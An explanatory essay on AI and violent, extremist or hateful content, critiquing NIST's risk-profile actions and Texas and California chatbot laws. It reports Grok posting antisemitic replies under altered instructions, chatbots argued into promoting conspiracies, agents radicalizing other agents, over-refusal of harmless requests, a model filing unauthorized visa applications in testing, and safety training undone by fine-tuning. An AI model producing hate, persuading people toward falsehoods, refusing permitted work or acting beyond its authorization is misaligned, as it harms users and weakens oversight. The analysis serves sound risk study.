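Some extremist content takes the form of entertainment. ISD, a London-based research group on extremism, found videos it calls "Slop Jihad", one of which shows Osama bin Laden working as a DJ at a party. Another series consists of mock potato chip advertisements featuring a young man whom Islamic State fighters murdered. A filter designed to detect threats or gore could easily miss these videos. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) describes how they might serve recruitment. An entertaining clip that breaks no rule might lead viewers to follow links to more extreme communities. This is plausible, but a collection of videos doesn't show how many viewers followed such links, or how many would have reached those communities anyway.

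Specialists are fairly restrained about AI's effect on terrorism. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, finds that language models can improve the efficiency and scale of some terrorist activities, but finds limited evidence that they fundamentally change terrorism. According to Asia Times, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, argued similarly in July 2026 that AI makes existing tactics cheaper, faster and easier. Fortune (2025) described militant groups as experimenting with AI without being sure what to do with it.

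These assessments support NIST's phrase "eased production". Almost everyone who has studied the question seems to agree that AI makes extremist content easier to produce, but nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect well. The evidence that AI has brought extremists a larger audience is much weaker.

### Grok in July 2025

One of the clearest cases of a chatbot spreading hate in public involved no extremist group. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on X. It praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and commented on a Jewish-sounding surname with the words "every damn time". xAI removed posts and apologized on July 12. It blamed a change in the bot's instructions, live for about 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. The instructions included matching the tone of the post it was answering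 and not being afraid to offend politically correct people.

Grok posted this material on X, where the public was already reading, so no one else had to distribute it. xAI had owned X since March 2025, so one company controlled both the model and the platform, but it still failed to prevent the posts. This makes the case a good example of what NIST calls "difficulty controlling public exposure".

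The usual tests would have had difficulty catching this case. "Every damn time" contains no slur, and readers have to know the antisemitic meme and see the surname to understand it. Running a benchmark on the underlying model a week earlier would not have revealed much either, because the problem came from new instructions combined with other people's posts. To find it, a company would have had to retest the whole product after changing a few sentences of its instructions.

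Other chatbots have produced hate because their operators wanted it. CREST, a British center for research on security threats, cites a February 2024 *Wired* report that Gab, a social network popular with the far right, had instructed its chatbots to deny the Holocaust. Gab was therefore never likely to add better safeguards. In both cases, the production and publication of the content are well documented, but it is unknown whether any reader became more antisemitic.

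### Whether AI can change beliefs

There is good evidence that AI-written text can persuade people. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which Americans read either real foreign propaganda or articles that GPT-3, a model from 2020, had written on the same themes. GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 44% of those who read GPT-3's version and 47% of those who read the original.

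Later experiments used conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared models, training methods and rhetorical strategies on political issues. Training and prompting a model to persuade had a larger effect than tailoring messages to the individual, and changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI discussing a neutral topic. The human persuaders had to type every message during the conversation and could not begin until the other person had replied. This kept them from pasting in AI text, but it also favors fast writers, which may explain part of the AI's advantage.

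The same ability can reduce false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it in three rounds, using evidence aimed at each person's own reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extends this to breaking news, where there is less settled evidence to cite. One experiment, on the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, included 1,982 people, 1,042 of whom held a conspiratorial belief about it.

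AI dialogue can either weaken or strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model told to argue for a conspiracy theory raised participants' belief in it by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as debunking lowered it. Standard GPT-4o argued for the theories even with its safeguards in place. Debunking more often produced shifts of 40 points or more, in 16% of participants compared with 7% for promotion. A corrective conversation afterward could also reverse the increase in belief, but a real propagandist would not provide one.

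Believing in chemtrails is very different from joining a violent movement. The closest experiment on radicalization, *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), used AI agents instead of people. Some agents tried to make others more extreme. Compared with a control group, the targets became more polarized, committed more money and time to the cause and expressed more willingness to go to war. Support for violent protest at first fell in both groups, but after about ten turns it was slightly higher among the targets than in the control group. These results may matter for networks of AI agents, but a language model's answer to a question about war is weak evidence of what a person would do.

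### What would show that AI eases radicalization

An uplift study would be the natural test. Researchers randomly give some people an AI system, leave the others with their existing tools, and compare the results. To test production, they could ask both groups to write a recruitment leaflet, with the control group using search engines and old material. Judges could then rate the leaflets without knowing which group wrote them, and the researchers would also record how long each group took.

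A second experiment would measure effects on beliefs by assigning readers to the AI leaflets, the human ones or a neutral text. Comparing the leaflets with the neutral text would show whether propaganda works at all, and comparing the AI leaflets with the human ones would show whether AI adds anything. Most persuasion experiments make only the first comparison. Ethics would limit the topics, because researchers shouldn't turn volunteers into extremists. They could use milder political views and correct the record afterward, but they wouldn't know how far the result applies to people already drawn to violence.

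Such studies are still hard to do well. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run them, and reports methodological problems at every stage and some emerging solutions, such as shared libraries of tasks. NIST is taking comments on its own draft about uplift, SP 2400-801, until February 22, 2027. An agreed method would help most with studies of production and beliefs.

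It would help much less with violence, because attacks are rare. According to World Border Congress' *When violence shapes identities in a larger pool of perpetrators*, Europol counted 45 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025, including failed and foiled ones. Chance could move such a count up or down by about seven from year to year, so a 10% increase due to AI would be too small to detect in the statistics. Investigators would have to look for AI's role case by case, as in Las Vegas and Palm Springs.

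## What NIST suggests organizations do, and where the actions fall short

Organizations launching a chatbot have to decide what to test, what to block and how to respond to failures before better studies of uplift are available. NIST suggests 212 actions, in more than 30 pages of tables, and tags 31 of them (15%) for dangerous, violent or hateful content. Eight of the 31 are under Govern, 7 under Map, 11 under Measure and 5 under Manage. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, a summary of the final version by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, puts the total number of suggested actions at over 400, which was the April draft's figure.

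Each table starts with an outcome from the AI RMF. Below it, NIST lists actions, each with an ID, advice and one or more risk tags. In the ID MS-2.11-002, for example, "MS" stands for Measure, "2.11" is the outcome on fairness and bias, and "002" marks the second action in that table. A line at the bottom names the kinds of work involved, such as AI deployment, for the whole table rather than for each action. NIST leaves each organization to decide which actions apply to it. Someone worried about violent content would therefore rely mainly on the tags to find the right advice, and a wrong or missing tag could mislead them.

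### One company's chatbot

Suppose a broadband company wants a chatbot to answer questions about bills and outages. It licenses a language model from a large developer and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on transcripts of old support calls. People who are about to lose their service are sometimes desperate, and a few threaten the technicians, but nobody at the company thinks of the chatbot as a dangerous product.

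The company first has to decide what would stop the launch. In GV-1.3-002, NIST suggests "minimum thresholds" for a go/no-go decision, but it doesn't give a number or a method for choosing one. The company might require that the chatbot never encourage self-harm in 500 test conversations. Even if the chatbot passed, its true failure rate could still be up to about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

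*Generative AI Risk Management Resources* (Hall and Atherton, 2024) offers an example of more specific guidance. It is based on the April draft of the profile, and NIST thanks Patrick Hall as a contributor in the profile itself. On its example scale, an incident of "moderate" likelihood happens 1 to 10 times a year, and one with "high" impact may involve loss of life. It suggests automated model tests for low-risk systems, adds red-teaming, in which people try to make the system fail, for medium-risk ones, and reserves structured experiments with human feedback for high-risk ones. A company that rated its billing chatbot low-risk would therefore never red-team it.

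In MP-1.1-004, NIST suggests that organizations document foreseeable illegal uses that exceed their risk tolerance. A company might list a customer who wants help wording a threat, or a stalker trying to get someone's address. But it has to set its risk tolerance before it can tell which uses to document.

In MP-3.4-006, NIST suggests that users and staff help test the system in scenarios such as "crisis situations". None of the other 30 tagged actions comes as close to addressing self-harm, but a broadband company could easily take the phrase to mean a regional outage. If the company does consider suicidal customers, it should ask clinicians to help write the tests and include some long conversations, since safeguards tend to weaken over many messages.

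NIST suggests checking training data for extremism and violence (MS-2.6-002), but the model's developer holds most of that data, and the company can check only its own transcripts. These will contain threats and abuse. NIST doesn't say whether to remove that material, although it does suggest removing weapons information where appropriate (MG-3.1-004). Removing the threats and abuse may not be right, because a chatbot trained without examples of angry customers may handle them badly.

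Someone has to read those transcripts, and MS-2.6-001 covers the health of workers exposed to offensive or violent material. It is one of the best actions in the set because it protects people the category's definition leaves out. In January 2023 *Time* reported that an OpenAI contractor had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. All four workers it interviewed described lasting psychological harm.

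MS-2.7-007 recommends red-teaming, and its examples are malicious code, phishing, prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) and attacks on the model itself. None of them involves violent or hateful content, although the action is tagged with this risk. A security firm could test everything on the list without checking how the model responds to a suicidal customer. An appendix defines red-teaming more broadly, including "harmful, or discriminatory outputs", and recommends testers who know the subject, so the company would do better to give its testers the appendix.

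Good evidence supports MS-2.7-008, which suggests verifying that fine-tuning has not compromised safety controls. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that harmless training data could weaken a model's safeguards, though less severely. The broadband company should therefore run the same tests before and after fine-tuning, even if its transcripts look harmless. In MS-2.6-003, NIST suggests re-evaluating a fine-tuned model's safety features when the model's risk exceeds the organization's tolerance, but a company would usually need the re-evaluation to know whether it does.

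In MS-2.11-002, NIST suggests sampling real traffic once the chatbot is running and having people label denigrating content. This measures what customers see and avoids the errors of automatic toxicity scores, but finding rare content requires a large sample. If 1 reply in 10,000 is denigrating, a sample of 1,000 replies will contain none about 90% of the time. The company would have to read about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

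### What a filter does to a million messages

In MG-3.2-005, the action most companies would think of first, NIST suggests filters to prevent "inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content". These use fixed rules or machine learning to flag problematic inputs and outputs. Suppose the broadband company's chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages a year and 1,000 of them are dangerous, either because they threaten someone or because the customer may be suicidal. The company buys a filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

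| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or 8.7%, are right, and the filter still misses 50 dangerous messages. The filter isn't especially bad, but harmless messages outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging the filter, because it is right about 99.0% of messages, while a filter that flagged nothing would be right about 99.9%.

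Whether these numbers are acceptable depends on what the company does with flagged messages. If the chatbot refuses to answer them, 9,990 harmless messages go unanswered, perhaps including one about how to kill a frozen download. If an employee spends a minute on each flagged message instead, the company pays for about 182 hours of reading a year, a small expense for a chance to help 950 people. NIST suggests human moderators in MG-3.2-008 but doesn't tag that action with this risk category.

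The company could also make the filter stricter about what it flags. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless messages but caught only 80% of dangerous ones, it would flag 1,799 messages, and 44% of those flags would be correct. It would miss 200 dangerous messages instead of 50. NIST doesn't mention this trade-off or suggest measuring a content filter's error rates, though in MS-2.7-005 it does suggest measuring false positives and false negatives for content provenance (records of where content came from).

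Suppose one of the 50 missed messages comes from a man who writes that he won't be around to pay next month's bill, and the chatbot offers him a payment plan. In MG-4.2-002, NIST sensibly suggests practicing incident response plans and studying the causes of incidents afterward. But those plans are for "the generation of inappropriate or harmful content", and a payment plan is neither inappropriate nor harmful, so a company that followed the wording literally would not treat this as an incident. Its plan should also cover missed warnings, and specify who reads them at night and whom that person may call.

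### Missing words and misplaced tags

None of the 212 actions mentions self-harm, suicide or radicalization, although the category's definition includes both self-harm and radicalizing content. Three actions name hateful content or hate speech, but none is tagged with this category. An organization that filtered the tables by this tag would miss those three and several other relevant actions.

| Action | What NIST suggests | Tags it carries instead |
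|---|---|---|
| MS-2.11-001 | Use benchmarks for stereotyping and hateful content | Harmful bias |
| MS-2.11-004 | Review training data for bias, including the filtering of hate speech | Harmful bias |
| MS-2.13-001 | Show that metrics measure the concept they claim to, with hateful content as an example | Confabulation, information integrity, harmful bias |
| MS-2.6-007 | Test whether people can get around safety measures | CBRN, information security |
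| GV-3.2-003 | Decide which queries a chatbot should refuse | Human-AI configuration |
| GV-1.3-007 | Plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk | CBRN, information security, information integrity |

MS-2.13-001 may be the most serious omission. It concerns construct validity, which toxicity scores lack when researchers use them to measure hate or radicalization.

The most likely explanation is that NIST moved hateful content out of the draft's bias risk but did not move the related actions. The same change apparently affected MS-2.11-001, which recommends a benchmark called "Real Hateful or Harmful Prompts". This is probably RealToxicityPrompts with the word "toxicity" replaced, and readers would have trouble finding it under NIST's name. GV-1.4-002 has the tag "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the twelve risks.

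Some actions with this tag don't seem to belong in the category. MS-2.2-002 is about how provenance data interacts with privacy. MS-2.12-001 is a single sentence about safety to "physical environments" and appears in a table on environmental impact. It could conceivably apply to a robot, but not to anything in this category's definition. MS-2.12-001 and MS-2.6-003, which is about fine-tuned models, are the only two actions that carry this tag alone.

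NIST has a reasonable defense against part of this criticism. The profile is voluntary and covers every sector, and no single threshold would suit a broadband company, a hospital and a game studio. NIST also limited its working group to four themes (governance, content provenance, testing before deployment, and incident disclosure), tells readers to use the wider AI RMF as well, and says that later versions will add more. This justifies leaving out a universal number, but not leaving out advice on how to choose one. It also has no bearing on the tags, which NIST could correct quickly.

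### Over-refusal and lawful speech

The tables also include little about blocking too much. GV-3.2-003 covers what a chatbot should refuse, but NIST never suggests counting the harmless requests it refuses by mistake. The closest action, MS-1.1-005, is about keeping outputs valid and accurate while testing new ways to measure risk, and it isn't tagged with this category. A company following the 31 tagged actions could therefore keep tightening its filter and measure only improvement, even if the filter blocked more harmless requests.

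XSTest, a 2023 paper by Paul Röttger and colleagues, had already documented the problem. It includes 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Llama 2, with its original instructions, refused more than a third of them outright. Developers have since replaced the models tested, but the method is still useful. The broadband company could write 250 harmless messages of its own, with words like "kill", "cut off" and "dead", and include them in its go/no-go test.

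Free speech advocates object more broadly to restrictive content rules. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reported in February 2024 that major chatbots refused about 40% of its 140 prompts on controversial subjects. It argued that companies' rules on hate speech and misinformation were vague and went further than international human rights standards. The report predates the profile and concerns companies' policies, but the objection applies to some of NIST's wording. GV-1.4-001 is about preventing content that "violates the law", which is a fairly clear limit. The filters in MG-3.2-005 also cover "inappropriate" content, which NIST doesn't define. That could include lawful speech, since a lot of offensive and even hateful speech is legal in the United States. NIST also gives all companies the same advice, though a broadband company doesn't need its chatbot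 to discuss immigration, while a general-purpose assistant that refuses to discuss it fails students, journalists and people who want to argue against hate.

### What force the actions have

The actions are voluntary, but Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that companies might be able to cite them to defend against claims of negligence or bias. Texas has also named the profile in a statute.

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, also known as HB 149, bans developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to others or crime. The ban's subject matter is very close to NIST's category, but the ban is much narrower because it requires intent. If the broadband company's chatbot encouraged a customer to hurt himself and the company had not intended it, the company would not have broken this rule.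 Someone else's misuse of a company's system also does not make the company liable.

The defense that involves NIST is narrow. A company avoids liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including outside feedback and testing such as red-teaming, neither of which requires using the profile. An internal review counts only if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of the profile or another recognized framework. A company seems unlikely to learn from an internal review that it had been intentionally encouraging suicide, unless an employee had acted without permission. It is unclear what substantial compliance with 212 optional actions would mean, but a company that had recorded which actions it rejected, and why, would probably have a stronger argument that it had complied.

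Only the state attorney general can enforce the ban in court, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation before a lawsuit. Penalties then range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, with daily penalties if it continues. The Texas Legislature also barred reading the chapter to impose any requirement that harms free speech. The act has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. It may not last in this form, since the governor acknowledged in a signing statement filed with the bill that federal law might one day prohibit states from enforcing such rules.

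California took nearly the opposite approach. Its *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, imposes specific duties that don't depend on intent. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details online. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, the date the National Law Review reported when the governor signed it.

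These are the concrete instructions on self-harm that NIST's tables lack, but they wouldn't apply to the broadband company because California's law exempts bots used only for customer service. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that the law may affect some chatbots not designed purely for social use, so the exemption might become doubtful if the company gave its bot a name, a personality and a memory of past chats.

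From July 1, 2027, California requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but that count won't show how many of those users were in danger. If a companion app used the broadband company's filter and sent a referral for every flag, it would report 10,940 referrals, whether 950 of those users were in danger or none. The count would also leave out everyone the filter missed. An earlier version of the bill required third-party audits, which might have caught these problems. According to a California Legislature analysis, self-reporting replaced the audits, and the bill lost some support because of changes like this one.

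NIST has since returned to the subject in its work on incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented by two NIST staff members at a workshop on May 14, 2026, proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. It listed help with crime under misuse and "encouraging user delusions or self-harm" under malfunction. Separating misuse from malfunction distinguishes the letter-writer's case from the teenager's, which NIST did not do within the category in 2024. The malfunction group also includes the harm missing from the action tables.

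This work may still not lead to advice the broadband company can use. Raunak and Cihon planned separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, but they planned to focus on harm to "national security and public safety", which might exclude harm to a single customer in distress. In its November bulletin on the workshop report, IR 8621, NIST named an update to its cybersecurity incident guidelines as a key area for future work, along with possible new resources for model developers. NIST also wants to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, which would help a company whose chatbot runs on someone else's model.

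Other federal work has concentrated on incidents during model development. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website during testing. After Anthropic disclosed this in October, the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. NIST and two security agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. Those practices don't cover incidents after deployment, such as when a broadband company's chatbot is answering a customer's question about a bill.
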